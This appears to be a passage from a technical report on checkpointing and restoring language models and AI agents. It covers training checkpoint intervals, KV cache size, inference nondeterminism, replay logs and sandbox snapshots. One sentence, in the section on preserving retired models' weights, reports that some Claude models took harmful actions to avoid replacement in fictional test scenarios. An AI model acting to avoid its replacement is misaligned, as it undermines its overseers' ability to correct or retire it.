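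The table applies the rule to Llama and to two more recent clusters. Lablup's figures come from August to December 2025. The last row uses the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

| Run | Time between failures | Pause per checkpoint | Best interval | Average work lost per failure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 60 s (assumed) | 19 min | 9.6 min | 10% |
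| Llama 3.1, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 5 s (assumed) | 5.6 min | 2.8 min | 3% |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 56.2 hours | 18 s (estimated) | 45 min | 22 min | 1.3% |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 18 min | 5 s (assumed) | 1.7 min | 0.9 min | 10% |

During the main phase of training, Lablup's cluster saved every 133.5 minutes, three times the best interval, for an overhead of 2.2% rather than 1.3%. The 23 failed runs lost an average of 59 minutes of work each, and loading the checkpoint and the training data took another 33 minutes. The rule leaves out this loading time because it is the same for every interval, but at the best interval, more time would have gone to loading than to lost work.

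The Young/Daly rule assumes that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. Lablup's failures did not quite fit this assumption, because operators sometimes ended a run just after a checkpoint, when little work was at risk. MLCommons uses a simpler guideline of about 20 checkpoints between failures. For Llama, this means a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, each taking at most 28 seconds if saving is to use no more than 5% of the run. With a 28-second pause, the Young/Daly rule gives an interval of 13 minutes. The two intervals are close enough that an operator has more to gain from shortening the pause than from refining the interval.

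### Saving without stopping

The weights change only at the end of a training step, when the optimizer runs, so the program can save them asynchronously, while the GPUs continue working on the rest of the step. It copies the state from GPU memory to the server's ordinary memory, and a background program then writes it to disk. The copying must not overlap with the optimizer's work, or the checkpoint will mix weights from two steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "mutation fence", which makes the optimizer wait until the program has copied every value it is about to change.

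Asynchronous saving still slows training, because the copy competes with training for the link between the GPU and the server. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports tests in which frequent checkpoints in a background thread made each training step about seven times as long. But Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance saved at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. The difference probably depends on how much data each GPU has to copy and how carefully the software schedules the copying. If 16,384 GPUs share Llama's 5.7 TB evenly, each saves only about 350 MB.

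A copy in a server's memory is quick to save and load, but it disappears if that server fails. ByteDance therefore keeps backups on machines that are unlikely to fail together. *BitSnap* (2025) keeps checkpoints from several steps in memory, so that if a failure damages the newest one, training can resume from an earlier one without reading from disk. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves recent changes in the server's own memory and that of its neighbours, and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. It completed checkpoints in under 10 seconds on models with up to 40 billion weights.

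Large training runs already seem to work this way. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. In one run with an 800-billion-weight model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to copy. Lockwood could observe only the shared storage, but he infers that operators save more often to disks inside the servers and copy only some of those checkpoints across. He advises customers that they need less storage speed than they might think, which is more credible because it goes against his employer's interest.

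Aljbab and Barrak compared several methods on the same eight GPUs, with up to 2.7 GB of state on each. In one common training setup, disk checkpoints slowed training by only 0.5%, and copies in a neighbour's memory loaded fastest, in about 17 milliseconds. Saving only when a warning arrives added no overhead beforehand and took about 0.9 seconds at the failure, but it gives no protection against a crash without warning. The overhead of memory copies ranged from 3.7% to 176% depending on how the GPUs shared the work, so a result from one arrangement is a poor guide to another. Reconnecting the GPUs could also take seconds, in which case the 17-millisecond load time makes little difference.

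ByteDance reached 97% productive time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Faster checkpoints explain only part of this, because its engineers also kept spare machines ready and isolated faulty ones quickly.

### Continuing on a different number of GPUs

In one stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used 16,384 GPUs in 128 groups of 128. Each group had 16 sets of eight GPUs. Each set held different layers of the model, and its eight GPUs split each layer between them. The 128 groups divided the optimizer state between them. A file saved from one GPU therefore holds only a small slice of the training state. After a failure, there may not be enough working GPUs to restore this arrangement.

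Loading the files onto a different number of GPUs is called resharding. The software has to know the full shape of each table of weights and which part of it each file contains. For example, if a table with 16,384 columns is split between eight GPUs, each file holds 2,048 columns. If the operator then switches to four GPUs, each needs 4,096 columns and has to read two of the old files. Wan and colleagues list mistakes in configuring resharding among the causes of jobs that hang.

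Even after a correct reshard, training may not resume exactly. The total batch size has to stay the same, so Meta halved the amount of text each group received when the number of groups doubled. Each random-number state also belongs to one of the old GPUs, which may have no equivalent in the new arrangement.

Training can sometimes continue without a reload after a GPU is lost, depending on whether the remaining GPUs hold everything the lost one did. In six of the configurations that Aljbab and Barrak tested, a single crash stopped all training.

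Salpekar and colleagues use complete copies of the model to keep much larger jobs running. With 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Loading the checkpoint took less than half of the restart time. Connecting 98,000 GPUs to each other took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000.

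Their system divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 replicas, each of which holds a complete model and trains on different text. After each step, the replicas add up their gradients and all make the same change to their weights. If a GPU fails, only its own replica restarts. Suppose that replica is ready to rejoin when the others are about to train step 100:

1. The healthy replicas begin step 100.
2. Meanwhile, the restarted replica copies the state from the end of step 99 directly from them.
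3. At the end of the step, the healthy replicas send their gradients, and the restarted one sends zeros.
4. All of them apply the same total to the same weights and begin step 101 together.

On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the interruption from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on training to 80%. The run differs somewhat from one without the failure because some steps use less text than planned. The researchers found no significant loss of quality, but they tested this on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there. Meta accepts the difference at this scale because waiting for an exact run would waste more than half of the time.

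### How large the KV cache is

Once training has finished, the optimizer state is no longer needed and the weights normally stay fixed, except in systems that continue learning during use. What changes from one token to the next is the conversation and its KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model stores keys, which later tokens use to find relevant earlier ones, and values, which hold the information they then take from them. The size of the cache in bytes is

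2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers a key or value contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token needs

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

or about half a megabyte. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is a long session for a coding agent, needs a cache of 52 GB. Meta measured an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so the text of the same conversation fills about 0.4 MB. The cache is about 130,000 times larger than the text it came from.

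Meta designed the model to need a smaller cache. The model has 128 attention heads, which search the earlier text in parallel, and each group of 16 shares one set of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would take 826 GB, slightly more than the weights. Some other models compress their caches or limit how far back some layers can look, so the formula overestimates the size of their caches.

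### Storing the cache or recomputing it

An operator who saves a conversation can store the cache or rebuild it later by running the whole text through the model again. Storing the cache saves time if reading it from the file is faster than rebuilding it.

For the 100,000-token conversation, the calculation takes about 1.2 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Two thirds of them come from the weights, at roughly two operations per weight per token, and the rest from comparing tokens with each other. Eight H100s do not have enough memory for the compact weights. On 16, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, about the rate Meta reached in training, the rebuild would take about 19 seconds. Reading 52 GB from storage takes 5 seconds at 10 GB per second, but 26 seconds at 2 GB per second. The two methods take the same time at about 2.7 GB per second.

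For a short conversation, the break-even point is closer to 4 GB per second. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of that length, so storing the cache makes more sense for long conversations.

The stronger argument against storing caches is the space they take. Caches for a thousand idle conversations of this length would fill 52 TB, almost ten times the size of the training checkpoint, while the text of those conversations would fit in 0.4 GB. This helps to explain why providers keep caches for minutes or hours rather than months. A stored cache also works only with the weights that produced it, so it becomes useless when the provider replaces the model. Copying the cache makes sense when an operator moves an active conversation to another server. If a conversation may continue next week, saving only the text is better,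 despite the delay while the cache is rebuilt.

### What a transcript leaves out

A program can rebuild the cache correctly only if it has every token the model processed, in the same order. The transcript a user sees often lacks some of those tokens.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers return only a summary of it or nothing. Suppose the coding agent from the tax example traces the error to rounding in its reasoning, rules out two other causes, and then writes only "I'll edit the checkout file." If the company restores the agent from the visible messages, the reasons for that choice are missing, and the agent may investigate the two other causes again. Some services delete the reasoning after each finished answer anyway, so the loss matters most when an operator saves an agent in the middle of a task.

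During a long conversation, the harness may drop old tool results or replace messages with a summary, so the model can no longer see the original text. If the harness then restores the conversation from the full log, the model receives details that were no longer in its context when the conversation was saved, and it may act differently. The operator therefore needs a record of the text the model received at each call, in addition to the full history.

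Even correctly saved text can produce different tokens when the software encodes it again. A model may have written a word as two tokens when the software would normally encode that word as one. The restored model then receives different input from the same text. Saving the token numbers avoids this and takes about as little space as saving the text.

The settings of the sampler, which picks each next token from the model's list of candidates, are usually missing as well. One setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely candidates. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. A developer who restores a conversation with the wrong temperature changes the agent's behaviour without changing any of its text. Repeating the same random choices also requires the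 state of the sampler's random-number generator.

Finally, the transcript may not identify the exact model. Developers can often request a model by a general name, which the provider later assigns to a newer version. The new model can read the old conversation, but its weights are different, so it is likely to answer differently. A developer should therefore record the full version name with every call, along with the instructions and tool descriptions sent to the model. That record is useful in practice only while someone still has the weights and is willing to run them.

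### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with a report on the model's deployment. Anthropic's reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced in tests with fictional scenarios. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's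 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to run the model again, but does not by itself keep it available. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's current developer page, says only that the company "hopes" to make past models public again at some point. The difference is largely due to cost. Anthropic describes storing weights as cheap, but the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number. In its 2025 commitments, Anthropic said it was exploring keeping selected models available after retirement as it reduces that cost.

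The commitment does not cover optimizer state. Anthropic could still train a preserved model further with a new optimizer, but it could not exactly continue the original training run without the old state. The commitment also does not cover customers' conversations, caches or agent files, so customers have to keep their own messages, settings and tool descriptions.

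## Why a correctly restored model can continue differently

A restored model may continue a conversation differently even if the operator has kept the weights, the settings, the software and every token of the conversation. Either the checkpoint lacks something else that influences the output, which the operator can fix by recording more, or the checkpoint is complete but the computation is not repeatable. In the second case, the operator has to change how the model runs or log its results.

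A correctly restored model can continue differently if the sampler's random-number state doesn't stay with the right request. A model server handles many requests at once, each in its own slot, and may move a request to another slot partway through. If the server keeps one generator per slot, the moved request receives different random numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for repeatable output, therefore attaches the generator's state to the request.

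Missing state can also look like a hardware effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared outputs from several GPU types. One of the models they tested, Llama 3.2, has a template that inserts the current date into the instructions, so the model's input changed when tests ran past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs on different GPUs in tests that otherwise showed no difference. Checking that the model received exactly the same tokens can rule out this cause before the hardware is investigated.

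### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

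Most language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 last gives 1.0078. Adding 1 to either small number first rounds to 1, and adding the other then rounds to 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same result in both orders for these numbers, but not for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 400 billion additions to produce one token, so such differences have many chances to occur.

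### What changes the order

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of a GPU's parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for models that generate text. Some kernels add numbers in whatever order the GPU's processors finish, but language models normally don't use those kernels to generate text. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

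According to the lab, the main cause is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a GPU with two processors that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the GPU splits the addition to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough to do without splitting, so it adds each request's numbers in order and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

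The server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same requests at the same moments. A customer can't arrange that, because the batch depends on what other customers are sending. Their traffic helps determine the agent's next step, so under the strict definition it is part of the agent's state, but no checkpoint of the agent includes it.

A restore can change the order in other ways. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, by comparing every bit of the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The table combines some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM's normal settings with measurements from the other studies.

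| What differs | Why the order changes | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | The GPU splits sums differently | Qin and colleagues: 177 of 296 comparisons matched |
| Reading text in bulk or generating it token by token | The two tasks use different kernels or splits | Qin and colleagues: 53 of 384 comparisons matched |
| GPU type | Software chooses other kernels, and the chips' arithmetic differs | Cooper and colleagues: an A100 and an L40S disagreed on all seven matrix multiplications tested, even in FP32 |
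| Kernel choice | Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest | Cooper and colleagues: repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice in one of nine cases |
| Number of GPUs | Each GPU adds up its part before they combine the results | Yuan and colleagues: probabilities tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two |

The second row applies when an operator rebuilds a KV cache from saved text. The original server computed the cache for the model's own replies token by token, while the new server processes them in bulk, so the values in the two caches may differ in their last digits. The kernel search can cause a difference even on the same machine, if a restarted server repeats the search and two kernels are almost equally fast.

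### How one different token changes the rest

These errors usually leave the text unchanged. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, so a small error changes the choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead.

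Restoring the random-number generator does not prevent this at higher temperatures. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "know" if the number is below that word's probability. If the probability is above 0.48 in the first run but below it in the second, a draw of 0.48 picks "know" in the first run and another word in the second.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often this should happen. The gap between the two best scores was typically between 4 and 19, and even at 4 the first token is about 55 times as likely as the second. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. In BF16, changing the GPU type typically shifted the gap by 0.063. That puts roughly 0.6% of tokens at risk, and since only shifts in one direction change the choice, p, the chance of a different token, is about 0.3% at each position. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one change is

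1 − (1 − p)^L

This gives a 27% chance of a change over 100 tokens and 96% over 1,000. With FP32 arithmetic, the typical shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, which lowers the chance over 1,000 tokens to about 0.1%. Higher precision makes changes rarer but never rules them out, because some gaps are always smaller than the remaining error.

Once one token of the output differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens of output each. The two outputs for a request were often identical for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. For an agent, the changed text may contain a command, and the result of that command becomes part of its next input.

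### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

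Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, produced differing outputs across these combinations for more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics test when run in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or almost three problems. Restoring a model onto different hardware could therefore change which problems it solves.

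Cooper and colleagues found that between 31% and 100% of problems gave different outputs on at least two of three GPU types. On a single GPU type, up to 25% of repeated runs differed because they were batched differently. These tests used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the rates for much larger models could be higher or lower.

### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's "batch-invariant" kernels always split a sum in the same way, whatever the batch size. This is harder for long texts, because the GPU has to divide the KV cache between its processors. If it divides 1,000 entries into four equal parts, the boundaries move whenever it needs a different number of parts. The lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 entries become three parts of 256 and a remainder of 232.

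A fixed split cannot suit every batch, so the GPU does some work inefficiently. In the lab's speed test, ordinary vLLM produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that SGLang's developers built on the lab's kernels. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode too.

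Researchers have since measured the cost of these modes and proposed alternatives.

| Method | How it works | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Splits sums the same way for every batch | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second than normal (Zhao and colleagues) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | The same | 24–36% fewer than normal with many queued requests (Gond and colleagues) |
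| LLM-42 | Generates tokens normally, then checks them in blocks of fixed size | 2% fewer than normal when one request in 11 must be repeatable |
| CoRun | Reads each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to the same size with dummy requests | 15–324% more than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| Vosti | Uses fixed kernels, with a computer-checked proof | 1.4–3.2 times as many generated tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

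The first two rows come from different models and hardware, so they are not enough to conclude that SGLang's mode slows the server less than vLLM's, although Qin and colleagues also found it faster. Both modes slow down every request on the server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that had to be repeatable to ten ordinary ones on SGLang, the speed for all eleven fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 in normal mode. LLM-42 reached 911 because it checks only the requests that must be repeatable. If a token fails the check, LLM-42 discards it and everything after it, then continues from the checked version. In the worst of Gond and colleagues' main tests, it recomputed 11% of the tokens.

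CoRun suits large jobs that keep all its slots full. With only one active request, it is slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once it pads the batch beyond 64 slots, and the main tests used 256 slots. It would be a poor choice for restoring a single agent at night.

These modes do not always produce matching results. In tests by Qin and colleagues, vLLM's mode produced matching results in all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the modes of vLLM and SGLang did so in only 209 to 447 of the 784, depending on the program and the attention kernel. One cause was a kernel that chose its method based on the length of the longest text in the batch. Many of these differences would not change a token, and the researchers do not necessarily regard them as bugs. But operators who rely on such a mode should test it with the model and kernels they will use.

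Vosti's output matched in every comparison on seven models, but it runs on only one GPU, and its proof covers only a fixed model, hardware and software. CoRun's guarantee has similar conditions. Neither guarantees the same output after a restore onto another type of GPU.

Two other methods address changes of hardware. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, which makes differences rare. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also fixes the order of additions in the model's large matrix multiplications, so that three types of NVIDIA GPU give identical results for them. It removed all differences in output in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem in more than a thousand still differed, because ReproFuse leaves the attention kernel unchanged. ReproFuse was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. For changes in the number of GPUs,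 *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that add partial results in a tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

### Repeatable training

The usual explanation, that processors finish in random order, can be correct for training because training also computes gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common kernel for the gradients of attention adds numbers in the order they arrive. A widely used alternative avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic. Developers can still make whole training runs repeatable. Stoyanov and colleagues cite Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, which is designed to produce identical checkpoints when the same job runs twice on the same hardware and software. ByteDance's bit-for-bit checks of repeated training steps depend on this repeatability. A job that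 resumes on a different number of GPUs will usually not be repeatable in this way, because the GPUs then combine their gradients in a different order.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training program then adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. Developers often use separate software for the two tasks, so the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when nobody corrected for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, but it also ran smoothly with a standard statistical correction, so exact agreement helps but isn't essential. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

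### Logging the results and replaying them

An operator can avoid the problem of repeating a model's calculations by saving their results. While the agent works, the harness logs everything that it could not work out again from its own code and earlier entries:

- each request to the model and the reply, as token numbers
- each tool result, including errors and timeouts
- each clock reading, random number and new identifier that the harness uses
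- the order in which messages from subagents arrive

To replay the run, the operator starts the harness from its original state or a checkpoint. The harness runs its code as before, but whenever it would call the model or a tool, the replay software compares the request with the next log entry and returns the recorded result. Rounding and sampling don't affect the replay because it doesn't run the model. When the log ends, the harness is back in the state it had reached and can make live calls again. The sandbox needs its own checkpoint because the replay returns the recorded results of commands without repeating their changes to files.

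A replay can go wrong if the log is missing a single entry. Suppose the coding agent's two subagents report at almost the same time, and the harness passes their reports to the model in order of arrival without logging that order. The model replies, "Apply the second suggestion." If the reports arrive in the opposite order during the replay, that reply refers to the wrong suggestion. Software that returns log entries purely by position would apply that suggestion, but software that compares the full request with the logged one would detect the difference and stop.

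A change to the harness's code has a similar effect. If a developer adds a model call that checks each payment first, the old log contains no response to that call. The developer can keep the old version of the code for replaying old runs, or replay up to the first mismatch and continue with a live model. Only a run with the live model can show how the agent behaves with the new check, and the model's response may vary from run to run.

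Checkpoint tools that repeat logged GPU calls are less reliable because small differences can build up over a long job, as Stoyanov and colleagues note. A log of tokens limits this problem. An investigator who wants to see the model's internal calculations can feed it the logged tokens in order. The numbers may differ in their last digits, but the text can't drift because the log determines every token.

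### Whether a different continuation is a loss

Different continuations are clearly a problem for debugging and investigations. If a developer tries to fix the agent that paid twice, reruns it and sees it pay once, the change may have worked, or the agent may simply have taken a different path. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with certain batches, and Cooper and colleagues mention firms in finance, healthcare and law that must reproduce a model's exact response for an audit. A log is enough if the auditor only wants to know what the model wrote, but showing that this model produces that response requires repeatable computation. Thinking Machines Lab also rejects the argument that a little more randomness is harmless in systems that are already probabilistic, because the extra randomness can hide real errors.

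The case for identical output is much weaker when the goal is to finish a task. Gond and colleagues argue that most uses do not need it and that creative work benefits from variety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in general because it regards variation in a model's outputs as valuable. If an agent samples its tokens at random, a restored copy can also continue differently and still meet the weaker standard of producing the same outputs with the same probabilities.

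In practice, it matters most whether rounding makes the model worse on average. Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they present it as a reproducibility problem. They ran the AIME problems 16 times with random sampling on each of six hardware configurations. The average accuracy of the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between configurations. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 30 problems and 16 runs, so these results don't suggest that any configuration was worse.

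An average is less reassuring when a single action can do serious harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong folder at some step, a restored copy has about the same chance. But if the original has already passed that step safely, restoring a checkpoint from before that step makes the agent take the risk again.

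## Saving an agent together with the computer it works on

An agent chooses its next command based on its conversation, which describes the sandbox as it was at the checkpoint. If the restored sandbox is different, the model can continue exactly as before and still fail, because its commands no longer have the same effect.

Suppose the coding agent from the tax example has used its sandbox's command line to install a package that reads tax tables, start the trial shop as a background server, and set a shell variable called TAX_DB to the address of a test database. The package consists of files in a system folder outside the project. The server is a running process with test orders in its memory. The variable exists only in the memory of the shell, the program that reads and runs the agent's commands. Some harnesses start a new shell for each command, so the variable would disappear before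 the next turn even without a failure, but in this example one shell stays open throughout.

### What each boundary leaves out

Agent frameworks save the least. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, saves their configuration, memory, task progress, intermediate outputs and event history. By default, it does this after each completed task, and a resumed run does not repeat completed work. That saves time only if the effects of the work still exist. If "prepare the sandbox" is marked as complete but the sandbox is new, the agent starts the next task without the package, server or variable it had set up. LangGraph also saves only the agent's logical state and can't undo what commands did to the computer, according to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026).

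LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* describes a stricter framework that writes its snapshots as JSON, a text format. JSON cannot represent an open connection, so the whole snapshot fails if the saved data contains one. This failure is inconvenient, but the developer learns about the problem before relying on the snapshot.

Coding tools often save project files as well. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, takes a checkpoint before each user prompt, but tracks only the edits it makes with its own file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives the example of "sed -i", a shell command that edits a file in place. A rewind does not undo edits the agent makes with that command. Claude Code also skips linked files and the edits of most subagents. Cline, another coding agent, commits the project's files to a hidden Git repository after every tool use, so its checkpoints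 include changes made by commands. Neither tool saves the package in the system folder, the server or the variable.

According to *Checkpointing & resume* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, METR's evaluation software saves the transcript and any sandbox files the user has declared. A user who forgets to declare the system folder loses any package installed there. The software saves nothing unless the agent supports checkpoints, which most agents do not yet do.

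E2B's *Sandbox persistence* states that pausing a sandbox saves its files, its memory and all running processes, so the server and the variable survive. Clients outside the sandbox lose their connections and have to reconnect. Pausing takes about 4 seconds per GiB of memory, and resuming takes about one second.

Developers who need only the files can choose a smaller snapshot. According to E2B's *filesystem only snapshots*, the sandbox then restarts from its disk, so the package is still there but the server and the variable are gone. If an automatic pause is due while the host machine is still finishing an earlier snapshot, E2B retries for about two minutes, then falls back to saving only the files. The company says this never happens under normal conditions, but a developer who depends on the server should still check that it is running after a resume.

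State that a save leaves out will be missing from the new machine after crash recovery, but will still be on the old machine after undoing a mistake. The table compares a recovery that should bring back the package, server and variable with an undo that should remove them.

| What the checkpoint covers | Crash recovery on a new machine | Undo on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow (LangGraph, CrewAI) | All three are missing | All three remain |
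| Project files (Claude Code, Cline) | All three are missing | All three remain |
| The sandbox's files (E2B, files only) | The package is back, but the server and variable are missing | All three are gone |
| Files and memory (E2B, full) | All three are back | All three are gone |

If the user rewinds the project to a point before the tax package was installed, the project's list of required packages no longer includes it, but programs on that machine can still load it. This leftover package is easy to miss. The tests may pass on that machine and fail on a colleague's computer that doesn't have it.

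### How an agent copes with missing state

After a crash, these gaps affect a live model and a replay differently. The first experiment in *Crab*, by Wu and colleagues, used tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Without the files, the live model did better than the replay (28% against 6%), but with them it did worse (34% against 48%).

Without the files, the package from the example is missing. A replay sends the old commands in order even when one fails, so the first program that needs the package stops with an error, and later commands that depend on its output fail too. A live model can read the error, reinstall the package and carry on.

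More of the old commands work once the files are restored. Suppose the next command only checks whether the shop's page opens. In a replay, the check fails, but the following commands may still finish the task. A live model may try to fix the failure instead. Its conversation shows that the server was running a moment ago, so it may undo its latest edit, even though that edit was correct. It may also restart the server without setting TAX_DB, so that the shop uses the wrong database.

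Such detours fit the explanation Wu and colleagues suggest. Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the same model completed all 50 tasks when it restarted from the beginning. Working from a history that no longer matched the sandbox seems to have been harder for the model than starting with no history. This supports *Planarian*'s approach of giving the agent a description of the restored state.

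### What it costs to save everything

An operator could avoid these gaps by saving the files and processes after every turn. On a lightly loaded server, this adds almost no time. When Wu and colleagues ran 16 Claude Code sandboxes on a 128-core server, a typical Terminal-Bench task took 107 seconds both with full checkpoints and without any. With 96 sandboxes, full checkpoints raised the time from 126 to 476 seconds, which was slower than restarting every crashed task from the beginning.

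The processes were much slower to save than the files because CRIU has to write the processes' memory to disk. Copying 64 processes at once, with 1 GB of memory each, took 47 seconds, or about 1.4 GB per second for the whole server. The researchers stored the files in ZFS, a file system that can take a snapshot without copying the existing data, and each snapshot took at most about 22 milliseconds even under heavy load.

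Agents can exceed that rate. In the recorded Terminal-Bench runs, half of all turns took less than 3.34 seconds, and Wu and colleagues calculated that 100 sandboxes would typically request 17 checkpoints per second. They report that an agent's software normally uses 185 MB of memory between bursts of activity. Even if each checkpoint held only that much, the server would have to write 3.1 GB per second, more than twice the speed in the test.

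Most of this work is unnecessary because most turns make no lasting change to files or processes. Many only read a file or search for a word. In the three combinations of agent and benchmark that the researchers tested, the share of turns with no lasting change was 87%, 70% and 75%, and it was over 75% for all turns combined.

These turns are difficult to identify from the commands alone. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench runs, and a command such as "python script.py" might print a number, change a hundred files or start a server. Only 1% of the shell commands contained the symbol that starts a background process, and only 5.3% contained one that sends output to a file.

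### How Crab chooses what to save

Crab looks at what each command did to the computer instead of trying to predict it. It runs on the host, outside the sandboxes, and all requests from the agents to the model pass through it. After each turn, it works through four steps:

1. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab forwards it and treats the turn as finished.
2. Crab checks what has changed since the last checkpoint. It uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to record every operation that creates, changes, renames or deletes a file. It also checks whether any process has started or ended, and whether any process that is still running has written to its memory.
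3. Crab saves the files with ZFS, the processes with CRIU, both, or nothing.
4. If the model's reply arrives before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds the reply back. The agent therefore can't begin another turn before the last one is safe.

In the example, installing the package requires a file snapshot, and starting the server requires a process copy. Setting TAX_DB also requires a process copy, because it changes the shell's memory. But a long-lived shell writes to its memory whenever it runs a command, so this rule could require a process copy after almost every turn. The agents in the tests rarely needed one, probably because they ran most commands in short-lived shells.

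Models usually take seconds to reply, which gives Crab time to save the sandbox without delaying the agent. When several checkpoints compete for the disk, Crab gives priority to agents whose replies have already arrived.

Crab restores a saved state by combining the latest copy of the files with the latest copy of the processes, even if the copies come from different turns. If a server started on turn 10 and only a file changed on turn 11, Crab pairs the processes from turn 10 with the files from turn 11. The two copies fit together because the processes did not change between those turns.

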